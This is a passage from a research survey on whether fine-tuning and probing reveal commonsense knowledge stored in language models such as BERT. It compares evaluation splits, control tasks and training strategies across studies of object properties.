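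The rule scored 70.8% F1 with skip-gram vectors, an older kind that reflects which words occur near each other in text. It scored 68.8% with GloVe vectors and 72.0% with vectors from a version of BERT. All three scores are above the human estimate of 67% and close to the fine-tuned sentence classifier's 74%. When the rule took a majority vote among the three nearest objects, it scored only 51% to 56%, probably because most properties are rare and a vote rejects any property that only one of the three objects has.

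Copying from a neighbour does this well on the test, so the results can't show that the fine-tuned BERT did anything better, though BERT may have worked in some other way.

A defender of the test could reply that people also reason from similar cases, and that BERT learned in pre-training how similar peaches and apples are. Both points are fair, and they fit the argument's third premise. The score depends both on that similarity and on the fact that people eat apples in summer, which BERT learned from the labels.

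### Testing on properties the model has not seen

Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke therefore divided the same data in two more ways. In the property split, the model trains on 40 of the properties for all 514 objects and is tested on the other ten. This repeats with different properties held out until all have been tested. When the test covers what people eat in summer, the model has seen no training labels for that property. In the combined split, the model is tested on a third of the objects and a third of the properties, none of which appeared in training.

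The table gives F1 in percent. None of these models had the extra training on hypernyms and generic sentences that the paper later recommends.

| | Concept split | Property split | Combined split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 26.0 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| Always "yes" | 30.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, skip-gram | 70.8 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| Smaller BERT | 77.7 | 30.7 | 25.2 |
| Larger BERT | 75.3 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
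| Smaller RoBERTa | 41.0 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 73.7 | 26.9 | 9.4 |

Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 2 × 0.176 / 1.176 = 0.30, because recall is 1 and precision equals the share of true pairs, about 0.176. The smaller BERT did no better than this on new properties, and it did worse when the objects were also new.

These results confirm that scores on the concept split depend heavily on whether the same properties appeared in training. They are weaker evidence that BERT lacks knowledge of the new properties.

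After fine-tuning, the smaller RoBERTa scored 0.0 on the combined split. A coin flip scores 26.0, so the zero can't measure what the model learned in pre-training. Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke describe it as a complete failure to learn during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore hide knowledge as well as add it, so neither a low score nor a high one clearly shows what the model knew beforehand.

The amount of training data matters too. Forty properties are very few for learning how properties relate to objects in general, and the combined split leaves only four-ninths of the labelled pairs for training. Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke also ran the tests on the CSLB norms, which have 3,350 properties. On the property split of those norms, the smaller BERT scored 34.1%, while always answering "yes" scored 9.1%. Part of that advantage may come from easier questions, since the false pairs in this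 version are random mismatches.

#### The same test with a sentence classifier

The most important reservation concerns the design of the model. Forbes and colleagues gave BERT whole sentences, so that each layer could combine information about the object and the property. Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke used a bi-encoder, which consists of two separate copies of BERT. One turns the concept into a vector, the other turns the property into a vector, and the model estimates the probability that they belong together as

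p(yes) = σ(c · q),

where c is the concept's vector, q is the property's vector, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A product of 2, for example, becomes a probability of 0.88.

The design has practical advantages, such as fast searches through thousands of properties. But BERT's pre-training doesn't make the product of two such vectors meaningful. The two copies have to learn to make it meaningful from the labels, and 40 properties may be too few for what they learn to work on new properties. The drop to 30.7% was therefore measured on a different kind of model from the one that scored 74%.

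In *What do Deck Chairs and Sun Hats Have in Common?*, Gajbhiye, Bouraoui and colleagues (2023) later tested classifiers closer to the original design. They put the concept and property into one question, such as "Can peach be described as eaten in summer? [MASK]", then trained a classifier on the vector at [MASK] and fine-tuned the rest of the model with it. The table shows F1 on the same property split, again without extra training.

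| Model | Design | F1 on new properties |
|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT | Two separate encoders | 36.6 |
| Larger BERT | One question | 51.8 |
| Larger RoBERTa | One question | 58.8 |
| Larger DeBERTa | One question | 65.9 |

DeBERTa is a later masked language model from Microsoft. Its 65.9% is more than twice the score for always answering "yes".

With two encoders, the larger BERT fell 39 points, from 75.3% on the concept split to 36.6% on the property split. For a single classifier, the nearest comparison is a fall of 22 points, from the 74% reported by Forbes and colleagues to the later paper's 51.8%. This comparison is rough, because Forbes and colleagues wrote natural sentences for each property by hand, while the later paper used one template. Still, it suggests that a good part of the original drop came from the two-encoder design. Similar concepts do reveal many of the answers, but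 a fine-tuned BERT can do better on new properties than the two-encoder result implied.

Kteich, Li and colleagues agree in *Modelling Commonsense Commonalities with Multi-Facet Concept Embeddings* (2024) that the concept split is an inadequate test, because simple nearest-neighbour methods do well on it. Their best model adds a third encoder for the kind of property in question, such as colour or taste, and was also trained on extra data from ChatGPT and ConceptNet. It still scored lower on the property split (65.9%) than on the concept split (86.2%).

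Even the property split doesn't fully separate the two sources of knowledge. Several of the 50 properties nearly repeat each other, such as *is loud* and *produces sound*, or *lives in water* and *can swim*. If a model learns from the labels which objects produce sound, that helps it predict which are loud. The combined split would reduce this overlap, but Gajbhiye and colleagues used only the property split for their single classifiers.

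Their table does offer another way to learn about pre-training from fine-tuned models. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa were all fine-tuned on the same labels, so the labels cannot by themselves explain why DeBERTa finished 14 points ahead of BERT. The gap must come from differences that existed before fine-tuning, either in knowledge or in readiness to learn the task. RoBERTa's failures with two encoders show how much that readiness can vary. Comparisons like this can rank models, but they don't show how many of its correct answers DeBERTa already had before fine-tuning.

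### Does freezing the model solve the problem?

A probe still learns from its training data, even though the model's vectors stay fixed. If it has enough freedom, it can memorise the answers and use the vectors only to tell one word from another.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so *dog* might always count as a preposition. No model could have learned these labels in pre-training, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word.

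The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The vectors in the table come from ELMo.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second can learn nearly any labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units made the probe much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also helped with this task. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, did not reliably help.

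Accuracy alone can also make comparisons between models misleading. A linear probe scored 96.3% on a network whose layers for combining information across words had random weights, less than a point below its score on ELMo's first layer. The probe could apparently predict most labels correctly from the word itself.

#### Objections to random labels

Other researchers accept the need for a control but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is too unlike language. A word such as *love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the probe alone is responsible for learning the random labels. Its own prompt-based probe got 74% of them right, which would make it the least selective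 probe in the comparison, although its other tests suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) keeps Hewitt and Liang's data but measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels using the vectors. Memorising thousands of labels takes a long code, so a probe that does this scores badly even if its accuracy is high.

For commonsense tests, the control task has a more basic limit: it can detect a probe that memorises words, but not one that relies on similarity between different words, which is the problem with a concept split. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can learn random labels only for words that appear in its training data, and in a concept split none of the test concepts do. If a tester gave every object random properties, no probe could predict those of a new object. Every probe would therefore look highly selective, even one that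 answers questions about peaches by copying from apples.

### Predicting nonsense from BERT's vectors

Many studies train a mapping from word vectors to feature norms and treat accurate predictions as a sign that the vectors contain the features. For example, Turton (2021), in *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, reports that such a mapping can recover people's ratings of words from BERT's vectors. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, examined how well the same method would do if the features were wrong or meaningless.

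They took the smaller BERT's vectors from the input layer, before the network mixes in any context, and mapped them to three sets of norms:

- The McRae norms have 541 concepts and 2,526 features.
- The Buchanan norms have 4,436 concepts and 3,981 features.
- The Binder norms rate about 535 concepts on dimensions such as brightness and taste, of which the study used 62.

The mapping first compresses each vector from 768 numbers to between 20 and 80, depending on the norms, and then predicts all the features from those. Herasimchyk and colleagues tried a linear method and a small neural network, which performed almost equally well with suitable settings. They tested every mapping on concepts that were not in its training data.

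The score for McRae and Buchanan is the F1 of the ten features with the highest predicted values. The score for Binder is Spearman's correlation between predicted and actual ratings. The table gives the results of the linear method.

| What the mapping predicts | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real features, from BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| The real features, from the norms themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
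| Shuffled features, from BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Differences in word length, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

The second row is an upper limit. The mapping received the answers as its input and only had to reproduce them, but it still scored just 0.27 on the McRae norms. This is largely because 67% of the McRae features each belong to only one concept. If that concept is in the test set, the training data contain no example of the feature. BERT's 0.25 is therefore nearly as high as the method allows, and a better set of vectors could hardly have scored much higher.

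In the third row, each concept kept its number of features, but the features were random. The mapping still predicted some of them for new concepts. A new concept's random features have no connection with its vector, so this success must come from patterns in the table as a whole, such as some features being more common and therefore safer guesses. A baseline that gives every concept the ten most common features would show how much of the real score depends on BERT's vectors.

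The fourth row replaces each Binder rating with the difference in length between two words. *Sun* has three letters and *bright* has six, so the sun's "brightness" becomes 3, and its "taste" becomes 2. These numbers are meaningless as ratings, but the mapping predicted their order almost as well as that of the real ratings (0.71 against 0.74, not a statistically significant difference). Herasimchyk and colleagues suspect that the many tied ranks inflate the correlation. The order also changes little from one concept to the next. For *moon*, the values are 2 and 1, so brightness again comes first, and a mapping that learned one typical order and gave it for every word would do well.

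In a further test on the McRae norms, Herasimchyk and colleagues gave each concept the wrong categories. A raven, for example, might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building instead of a bird, an animal and a scavenger. F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They find this surprising, since categories are among the things word vectors reflect best. It is less surprising given that all the other features stayed correct. Concepts in these norms have about 13 features on average, and only three of the raven's are categories.

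#### Similarity as the explanation

The real features still scored two and a half times as high as the shuffled ones on the McRae norms, so BERT's vectors contribute something. To find out what, Herasimchyk and colleagues used a different measure. For each concept, they listed the ten most similar concepts according to the norms and counted how many were also among the ten most similar according to the predictions.

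| Share of neighbours recovered | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Shuffled features | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Differences in word length | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

On this measure, the real features score clearly higher, even for the Binder norms, where differences in word length had looked almost as predictable. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the mapping recovers which concepts are similar but not the features that make them similar. If BERT's vectors and the norms both place *raven* near *crow*, a mapping can give the raven the crow's features even if nothing in the raven's vector stands for being black or having wings. The nearest-neighbour rule led to a similar view of Forbes and colleagues' test.

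The experiments support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They show that accurate predictions are poor evidence that the vectors contain individual features, but the features may still be present, because vectors that contained them would also place similar concepts close together.

The study is also limited by its use of input-layer vectors, which have not yet passed through any of BERT's 12 layers. It therefore does not show what the network adds when it processes a word in a sentence. Herasimchyk and colleagues expect their objections to apply to other vectors too, because the low upper limits come from the norms and the method, but they did not test this.

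### The case for probing

Defenders of probing can answer that the faults lie in particular scores and controls, and that better ones exist. In *Where meaning lives*, for example, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models, including the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, for 58 features of words, such as how concrete or pleasant a word is and at what age people learn it. They used only linear probes, to keep the probes from learning the features themselves instead of reading them from the model. For every combination of feature, model and layer, they also trained the same probe on shuffled values.

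They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always gives the average value. With shuffled values, R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so the probes did worse than always giving the average. Herasimchyk and colleagues could predict nonsense under their measures, but these probes could not predict the shuffled values.

Tikhomirova and Wulff report selectivity, which here is the R² with the real values minus the R² with shuffled values. When the shuffled R² is negative, subtracting it raises the result. For example, a probe with an R² of 0.40 on the real values and −0.10 on shuffled ones would have a selectivity of 0.50. In that case, the raw R² is the more conservative figure.

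They also found that the probes recovered every feature better when a word's vectors came from 50 web sentences or from a short question about its meaning than when the word stood alone. The median gain in selectivity was 0.11. The last layer was not the best for any feature in any model. A probe of isolated words at one fixed layer, such as the one Herasimchyk and colleagues used, may therefore miss information that is available in other layers or when the word appears in context.

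However, shuffling does not remove the problem of similarity. It breaks the link between the vectors and everything known about the words, so a probe passes the control if it uses any real pattern. A probe that rates *peach* as concrete because similar words are concrete would pass as easily as one that reads concreteness from the vector.

To separate the two, a tester needs cases where judging by similar concepts leads to the wrong answer. The data of Forbes and colleagues already contains some. For example, *ostrich* is a test object, and most birds in the training set can fly. A probe that copies from similar concepts would probably predict that an ostrich can fly, while one that had found the property itself would not.

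## What can fine-tuning bring out that cloze prompts miss?

A model may fail a cloze test on a set of facts but judge similar facts correctly after fine-tuning. The labelled examples may have taught the model knowledge it lacked, or they may have elicited knowledge it already had from pre-training by showing it only what kind of answer to give.

### How to tell teaching from elicitation

If fine-tuning elicits knowledge the model already has, the gain should extend to properties that no training example mentions, whereas taught knowledge should stay close to the examples. Elicitation should also need very few examples, since a handful can show what the question is but can't convey many facts. A network with the same design but random weights has no knowledge to elicit, so any score it reaches after the same fine-tuning must come from the examples.

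The learning curves in this table are invented. Two pre-trained models and a network with random weights learn to answer yes-or-no questions about objects, where guessing would score 50%. The test objects do not occur in the training examples.

| Training examples | Model A | Model B | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| 16 | 79% | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| 4,096 | 84% | 84% | 65% |

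The first and last rows alone show nearly the same gain for A and B, but A gained 27 of its 32 points with just 16 examples. A model can't learn from 16 answers which of several hundred other objects have fur, so A must have had most of that knowledge before fine-tuning. B improved only as the number of labels grew, which suggests that it learned from them. It still finished 19 points above the random network, so its pre-training helped too. Pre-training may have helped by letting B copy answers between similar objects, such as peaches and apples.

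A fast rise in accuracy during fine-tuning suggests that a model already had the knowledge, but only if a randomly initialized network does not improve equally fast. If it does, the examples probably contain a shortcut. A slow rise does not prove that the model lacked the knowledge, because the model may hold a fact in a form that takes thousands of examples to reach. Talmor and colleagues built their 2020 test suite *oLMpics* around comparing each model's learning curve with those of controls.

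None of the experiments below fully tracks how performance changes as the number of training examples grows from a few upwards, so their results have to be judged mainly by what the training data contained and how much the trained part of the model could have learned.

### Typical properties and entailment

When Apidianaki and Garí Soler blanked out the quantifier in sentences like "[MASK] apples are red", BERT showed no sign of distinguishing properties of a whole kind from properties of some members. They then tested the same distinction with trained classifiers, using 1,566 adjective-noun pairs. In half of the pairs, the adjective describes nearly all members of the kind, as in "healthy banana".

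Their first classifier left BERT's weights frozen. For each adjective-noun pair, they took a sentence containing it, such as one about "the size of a small tangerine", and made a copy without the adjective. They expected a typical adjective to change the noun's meaning less than an untypical one, so deleting *small* should change BERT's vector for *tangerine* less than deleting *rotten*. The best version of the classifier used only two numbers per pair, the similarity and the distance between the noun's vectors in the two sentences.

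No adjective in a test set appeared in the matching training set. Otherwise, a classifier could have learned to accept *small* every time, since people list it for 120 of the 509 nouns. The table compares the frozen classifier with a fine-tuned BERT and with word2vec, an older set of word vectors.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "typical" | 0.507 | 0.507 | 1.000 | 0.672 |
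| word2vec with a trained classifier | 0.559 | 0.601 | 0.372 | 0.455 |
| BERT, frozen | 0.658 | 0.676 | 0.633 | 0.648 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.697 | 0.778 | 0.561 | 0.646 |

The result with BERT frozen looks like elicitation of knowledge the model already had. A classifier with two inputs has only three adjustable weights, far too few to store facts about adjectives, and it was tested on adjectives that were not in its training data. It still scored 15 points higher than always answering "typical". The information it used must have been in BERT's vectors or in some regularity in the sentences.

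The sentences do contain one possible regularity. Apidianaki and Garí Soler found no natural sentence for 588 pairs, so they compared "raspberries are edible" with the single word "raspberries". They had taken some of the untypical pairs from the same web text that supplied the sentences, so those pairs always had a sentence. A missing sentence may therefore have indicated that the adjective was typical. Giving BERT only the two-word phrase removes this clue, but it also removes useful context. Accuracy then fell to 0.586 for the frozen version and 0.636 for the fine-tuned one. Both are still above 0.507, but the frozen version's lead is much smaller.

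Fine-tuning the whole network added four points of accuracy, or about 55 more correct answers among the 1,409 test pairs. F1 did not improve, because the fine-tuned model accepted fewer pairs, although a larger share of those it accepted were correct. The frozen classifier's F1 also varied from 0.553 to 0.740 across the five test sets. The extra four points are therefore weak evidence that updating BERT's weights brought out anything more.

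#### When adding an adjective changes nothing

A second experiment used AddOne, an existing dataset of sentence pairs that differ by one adjective. In one pair, the first sentence is about whether "our culture has changed" and the second is about whether "our traditional culture" has. The model has to predict whether the first sentence entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is.

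| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for each adjective | 0.922 | 0.680 |
| Earlier recurrent network | 0.873 | 0.510 |
| BERT, usual classifier | 0.147 | 0.257 |
| BERT, classifier on the noun and adjective | 0.912 | 0.696 |
| People | 0.933 | 0.730 |

The first row comes from a rule that gives each adjective whichever answer was more common for it in training, ignoring the noun and the rest of the sentence. BERT beats this rule by 0.016 on F1 and loses to it by 0.010 on accuracy. The test set has only about 390 pairs, so these scores imply that BERT found roughly seven more true entailments than the rule and raised about eleven more false alarms. Apidianaki and Garí Soler conclude that BERT successfully uses the information this task requires, but its similar score could come from what the training labels teach, which is all the rule uses.

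The third row shows how easily fine-tuning can fail. The usual classifier reads a single vector at the start of the input, and here it learned to answer "entailment" every time. Reading the vectors of the noun and the adjective instead raised accuracy from 0.147 to 0.912 with the same pre-trained model and labels. A poor score after fine-tuning, like a failed prompt, may therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

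### Training first on other facts

The two-encoder model of Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke did no better on unseen properties than always answering "yes". They tried to improve it by training it on other pairs of concepts and properties before the main fine-tuning. One set has 100,000 pairs of a concept and a hypernym from Microsoft's Concept Graph, whose categories are often very specific, such as "vitamin C rich food" for *strawberry*. A program made a second set of 8,186 pairs from such entries by removing the general category, here "food", which leaves *strawberry* paired with "vitamin C rich". A third set has 100,000 pairs made from short generic sentences, such as one saying that bananas are an important food in the tropics.

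As before, σ(c · q) is the estimated probability that the concept has the property. Training minimises the loss

L = − Σ log σ(c · q) − Σ log(1 − σ(c · q)),

where the first sum covers the true pairs in a batch and the second covers the false ones. If c · q is 2, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss if it is true and 2.13 if it is false, so the encoders learn to give true pairs large products and false pairs small ones.

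To create false pairs, a program draws a batch of eight concepts with one property each, pairs every concept with every property, and treats a pair as false unless the data list it. This gives up to 64 training pairs from 16 runs of the encoders. Some of the "false" pairs will be true, such as *banana* and *edible* when the data don't record that bananas are edible.

The table gives F1 in percent for the smaller BERT. On the combined split, both the objects and the properties are new. The last column gives results for the property split of the larger CSLB norms.

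| First trained on | Property split | Combined split | Property split, CSLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 30.7 | 25.2 | 34.1 |
| Hypernyms | 46.6 | 41.6 | 36.8 |
| Properties taken from hypernyms | 44.8 | 41.0 | 33.2 |
| Generic sentences | 50.7 | 46.0 | 37.2 |
| All three | 49.6 | 44.5 | 39.1 |

The gains on the first two splits are large, but some of the improvement probably comes from teaching the model new facts rather than eliciting what it already knew. The properties in these splits have no labels in the main training data, but the extra data contained facts about the same objects. For example, the Concept Graph lists the lion as a "large and dangerous carnivore", and being dangerous is one of the tested properties. Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke chose the pairs by confidence and the sentences by confidence and length, which would not exclude test facts.

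Other results suggest that these facts were not the main cause. The 8,186 derived pairs cover many kinds of concepts, so they can include only a small part of the roughly 4,500 true pairs in the test data. They still produced 14 of the 20 points gained with the generic sentences. The extra data helped much less on the CSLB norms, whose 3,350 properties already provide plenty of training.

The extra training may have taught the two encoders less about objects such as lions than about how to work together, which nothing in BERT's pre-training prepares them to do. With all three sets, the larger BERT rose from 36.6% to 49.3% on the property split. A later classifier that put the concept and the property into a single question reached 51.8% with the same BERT and no extra data (see the previous section). The smaller RoBERTa, which had scored 0.0% on the combined split, rose to 38.1%. To measure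 how much new facts contributed, an experimenter could remove every extra pair that mentions a test object and repeat the training.

#### Training on sentences about the same property

In *Distilling Semantic Concept Embeddings from Contrastively Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Li and Bouraoui (2023) tried to improve BERT's vectors with extra training, both without a knowledge base and with facts from ConceptNet. They collected up to 500 Wikipedia sentences about each concept, hid the concept's name, and averaged BERT's vectors at the blanks to represent the concept. A linear classifier for each of the 50 properties then predicted which concepts have it.

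The extra training brings together vectors from sentences that seem to express the same property. To find such sentences without a knowledge base, a program compares the words that their vectors' nearest neighbours belong to. If one vector's neighbours belong to *diver*, *shark*, *submarine* and *coral*, and another's to *diver*, *shark*, *coral* and *coral*, the lists share three entries out of a combined five, counting *coral* twice, so the overlap is 3/5. The program treats any pair with an overlap of at least one half as expressing the same property, here presumably being under water. The ConceptNet version instead pairs sentences that mention the same property, if ConceptNet records it for both concepts.

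Without this training, the larger BERT's vectors gave an F1 of 62.8%. Fine-tuning BERT on the automatically found pairs raised it to 67.4%, and using ConceptNet to find the pairs gave 68.3%. A third version left BERT frozen and learned only a linear map of its vectors. It achieved most of the gain from fine-tuning, with an F1 of 66.6%.

A linear map cannot add facts about particular concepts to vectors that lack them, so this improvement looks like better access to information that was already there. But the information may not have come from BERT's memory. The sentences hide the concept's name, so the vector reflects what 500 sentences reveal about it. If several of them mention a periscope and a crew, BERT can represent a submarine well without retrieving any stored facts about submarines. The experiment shows that retraining can make the information in vectors easier to extract, but it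 provides little evidence about facts that a cloze prompt failed to retrieve.

### Training on a knowledge base

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on ConceptNet itself. They randomly divided more than half a million entries into three parts for training, validation and testing, then rotated the parts' roles. The table gives the share of recorded answers that BERT ranked first and the share it ranked among its top 100 words, each averaged over 32 relations.

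| | Ranked first | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, before | 8% | 37% |
| Smaller BERT, after | 30% | 71% |
| Larger BERT, before | 7% | 37% |
| Larger BERT, after | 32% | 74% |

The scores could rise this much without BERT recalling any additional facts. With so many training entries, it can learn which words typically answer each relation, such as *metal* for what things are made of. A random split can also put closely related entries in both the training and test sets, for example one saying that two words are synonyms and another saying that they are related.

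Fine-tuning a BERT with random weights on the same entries would show how much a model can predict from such patterns alone. Zhong and colleagues did this for encyclopedic facts to estimate how many a network can predict from training data alone. Kwon and colleagues report no such control, so their result cannot show how much of the gain came from pre-training.

After fine-tuning, both BERT models confused opposite relations more often, which suggests that they had not learned what the relations mean. The share of words for which the smaller BERT gave the same first answer to a synonym prompt and an antonym prompt rose from 45% to between 71% and 80%, depending on the test part. For the larger BERT, it rose from 37% to between 45% and 54%. The test words differed before and after fine-tuning, but the share rose in every part.

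Kwon and colleagues write that fine-tuning greatly reduced a more serious error, in which the first answer belongs to the opposite relation. Their figures support this for only one of the two prompts. On synonym prompts, the share of recorded antonyms that the smaller BERT ranked first fell from 9% to 3–4%, but on antonym prompts, the share of synonyms it ranked first rose from 7% to 14–17%. Fine-tuning made BERT much better at producing words that ConceptNet contains, but not reliably better at choosing between two relations.

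COMET (2019), a left-to-right GPT model, takes training on a knowledge base further. It is fine-tuned on commonsense databases to write new entries, including phrases too long for a single blank, such as a person's reasons for an action. Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke tried a later version on a few everyday concepts and concluded that COMET is less suited to the properties of concepts than to events. For *banana*, its answers included "eaten as a snack" but also "black". It gave a lion "two legs" and called an airplane "very small". The examples are few, but they show that a model can learn the form of a commonsense entry without becoming reliable about the facts.

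### Controlling the answers in the training data

Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, directly tested what training examples contribute. They used two text-generating models, GPT-2 and Facebook's BART, and compared three methods that change a model to different degrees. These were full fine-tuning; prefix-tuning, which keeps the weights fixed but adds trained vectors to every layer; and AutoPrompt, which only searches for tokens to add to the input.

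The main task was ProtoQA, which asks for typical answers to questions such as "Name a vegetable that people like to steam". A model scores higher for answers that more people gave. BART's first answer scored 21% without training, 28% with AutoPrompt, 46% with prefix-tuning and 54% with full fine-tuning, compared with 78% for people.

Ma and colleagues then repeated the training on two subsets of the data. One had 18,855 examples whose answers share no words with the test answers, and the other had 17,461 examples whose questions resemble the test questions. Fine-tuning did drastically worse with the first subset, but with the second it did as well as with all 44,964 examples, so the amount of data can't explain the drop. AutoPrompt's scores hardly changed, and it beat both other methods when trained on the first subset. Prefix-tuning fell between the two.

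Ma and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model both the content and the format of a task, while AutoPrompt mainly elicits knowledge the model already has. This contrast fits the predictions well, since an elicited answer should not depend on whether the same answer occurred in training. But part of the drop may have another cause. When none of the correct test answers appears in training, fine-tuning can make those words less likely to be produced, so the model would score badly even on facts it had learned in pre-training.

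A second task, CommonGen, gives the model a few concepts and asks for a sentence that uses them all. Ma and colleagues compared training data that rarely mention the test concepts with a random selection of the same size. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap with sentences written by people, fine-tuning scored 31.5 with the first set and 34.1 with the random one. Prefix-tuning scored 32.8 and 33.4. The differences are in the same direction as on ProtoQA but much smaller, perhaps because the prompt already supplies most of the words the answer needs. AutoPrompt produced no meaningful sentences on this task.

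Ma and colleagues also rewrote 30 ProtoQA questions so that similar reasoning led to different answers. Fine-tuned BART's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 42.3% on the new questions, and 44.7% of its answers to them repeated its answers to the old ones. They took this as a sign that the model had memorised training answers. However, accuracy with AutoPrompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, fell by almost the same amount, from 43.7% to 30.9%. The new questions were probably just harder, as Ma and colleagues suggest, so this test is much weaker evidence of teaching than the two training sets are.

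### Practice questions before the real test

Peng and Decker (2026), in *What Survives a Loop?*, compared masked and left-to-right models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five answers per question. The questions start from ConceptNet relations, and several wrong answers relate to the same concept as the right one. For example, a waterfall and a bridge are both associated with a river, but only the waterfall is a good place to catch falling water in a cup.

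They fine-tuned each model on 8,500 of these questions, either directly or after training it on one of two other datasets. The first contained definitions and example sentences, and the second contained multiple-choice questions made from ConceptNet, such as "What can a bird do?" The table gives accuracy on 1,241 test questions for six published models of roughly the same size. Guessing would score 20%.

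| Model | Type | Direct | After definitions | After ConceptNet questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Masked | 50.1% | 50.7% | 52.8% |
| RoBERTa | Masked | 60.7% | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| DeBERTa | Masked | 61.9% | 62.3% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | Left-to-right | 31.8% | 43.4% | 49.8% |
| GPT-Neo | Left-to-right | 43.5% | 43.4% | 43.8% |
| OPT | Left-to-right | 49.3% | 49.4% | 52.4% |

The ConceptNet questions helped all six models, but they provide both practice in choosing among five answers and facts from the database behind the test. GPT-2 gained 18 points, while the others gained at most about 3. GPT-2 may have gained more because it had not learned to use the answer format from the 8,500 questions alone, though definitions, which give no practice in choosing answers, already raised its score by more than 11 points. Peng and Decker report only one run per configuration, so GPT-2's low direct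 score could also be partly due to chance.

Their own models show that a network's design can also greatly affect its fine-tuned score. They pre-trained eight networks on the same 3 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on the same questions. With a standard design, the left-to-right model scored 41.5% and the masked model 32.2%. With a design that runs the layers four times and lets each layer draw directly on earlier results, the scores were 46.4% and 45.7%. The masked model gained 13.5 points with no additional text or labels. The new design may have helped it learn more from the text, use what it had learned, or both.

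None of these comparisons includes a network fine-tuned without pre-training, so we cannot tell how much of even BERT's 50.1% came from fine-tuning on the questions.

### Information that the answer does not express

Elicitation rests on the assumption that a model can contain information missing from its ordinary answers. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, looked for such information in eight left-to-right models with up to 72 billion weights, much larger than BERT. They used 80 yes-or-no questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The model has to answer according to the premises.

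The models answered between 35% and 52.5% of the questions correctly. A linear probe on the vector at the prompt's last token recovered the correct answer at least 96.9% of the time in every model. Ding and Zhang trained the probe only on questions that agree with commonsense, so it couldn't have learned the answers to the unusual ones. A probe trained on shuffled labels was 30 to 36 points less accurate.

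The answer format also mattered. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.263 when asked whether one thing caused another, and 0.988 when asked to choose between the two causal directions, labeled A and B. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the second format did not teach it anything.

One reason for caution is that the probe's labels are partly confounded with the form of the question, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, so the probe may have relied partly on that form. They built stricter questions to address this, and with one model the probe got all of them right. The model's own answers were also all correct, though, so these questions confirm that the probe can work but don't show a gap between the probe and the model's answers.

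Second, the information came from the prompt, not from pre-training. The test counts a model as wrong if it answers that smoking causes cancer, even though that is the commonsense answer. The study supports the general point that a wrong answer can hide usable information, but it does not show that BERT has hidden knowledge of the properties of bears or balloons.

### Sorting the gains

The table lists the most likely explanation of each gain and an experiment that could test it.

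| Gain | Most likely explanation | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adjectives, frozen BERT (Apidianaki and Garí Soler) | Elicitation, unless the sentences gave labels away | Natural sentences for every pair |
| AutoPrompt on ProtoQA (Ma and colleagues) | Mostly elicitation | The same search on random weights |
| Choosing between A and B (Ding and Zhang) | Elicitation, but of information in the prompt | The same formats for facts learned in pre-training |
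| Full fine-tuning on ProtoQA (Ma and colleagues) | Largely teaching | A check for suppressed answers |
| ConceptNet fine-tuning (Kwon and colleagues) | Probably largely teaching | Random weights, and no related entries across parts |
| Hypernyms and generic sentences (Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke) | Unclear: facts and practice with the design | Extra data without the test objects |
| Adding an adjective (Apidianaki and Garí Soler) | Unclear: a rule learned from the labels does as well | Adjectives unseen in training |
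| Practice for CommonsenseQA (Peng and Decker) | Unclear: facts, format and chance | Repeated runs, and practice questions with false facts |

The gains that look most like drawing out what the model learned in pre-training come from methods that can learn very little themselves, such as a classifier with three weights or a few added tokens. These gains are fairly small or concern something other than stored facts. The largest gains come from methods that can learn thousands of answers, and it is hardest to measure how much pre-training contributed to those.

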